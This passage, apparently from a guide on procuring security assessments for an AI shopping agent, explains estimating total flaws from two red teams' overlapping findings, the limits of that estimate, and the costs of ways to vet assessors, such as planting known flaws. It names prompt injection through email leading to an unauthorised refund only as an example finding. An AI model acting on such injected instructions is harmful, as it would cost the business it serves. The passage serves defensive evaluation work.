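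Total = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the teams had shared only four flaws, it would have been 30.

It also assumes that the teams' finds are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find, and neither is usually true. Suppose the agent has six obvious flaws, which any competent team would find, and 100 obscure ones. Both teams find the six obvious flaws, and one also finds six obscure ones while the other finds four. There is a 78% chance that the teams have no obscure flaws in common. The reports would then contain 12 and 10 flaws with six in common, as before, but the true total would be 106.

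When some flaws are much easier to find than others, the estimate is too low, so the shop should read "about 20" as "probably at least 20". The estimate drops further if the teams use the same scanner, because it leads them to the same flaws regardless of how many exist. Dividing the work raises the estimate. If one team tests the website and the other tests the agent, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula would give no answer.

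Somebody also has to decide which findings match. One report might list "prompt injection through email" and the other "unauthorised refund" for the same attack. The shop should reproduce each finding before counting it, because false alarms that only one team reports make the estimate too high.

A second team is useful even without the formula. If it finds a serious flaw that the first team missed, the shop can fix the flaw and ask whether the first team missed it because of its scope or its skill.

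### What a small and a large buyer can afford

The table gives rough guesses at what each check would cost the furniture shop, which is buying a $20,000 assessment, and a bank buying a $200,000 one.

| Check | Furniture shop | Bank | How a poor seller could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | An hour or two | A few days, in a formal tender | Say yes to everything |
| Sample report | An hour | A day, for several sellers | Send its best one |
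| Talk with named testers | An hour | A day | Replace them later, if the contract allows it |
| Raw transcripts | A day's reading | A week's reading | Pad them with scanner output |
| Retest of fixes | A day or two | A week or two | Report only easy flaws |
| Five planted flaws | Two days' programming | A week or two, on a realistic copy | Get lucky |
| Paid trial | $3,000 per seller | $15,000 per seller | Send its best people |
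| Second team | $20,000 | $200,000 | Use the same tools as the first |

The shop can probably afford everything except the paid trials and the second team. The set of planted flaws is its best option, because it takes a programmer two days and tests the work the shop is paying for. The transcripts and the talk with the testers are the next best. A checklist is worth an hour, mainly to decide whom to talk to.

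The bank can run trials with three or four sellers on one test copy with planted flaws for less than a third of the price of the assessment. Hiring a second team every year is harder to justify. It makes most sense when the product can move a lot of money, or when the bank has used the same assessor for so long that it no longer knows what a different one might find.

Small buyers could get some of the same evidence by sharing the cost. Anderson mentions that the insurance industry has laboratories that test equipment for member companies. Fifty online shops could do something similar by building one test agent with planted flaws and paying ten assessors $3,000 each to attack it. Building the agent and checking the reports would add $20,000, bringing each shop's share to $1,000. The shops would have to plant new flaws for every round, because sellers would soon learn the old ones.
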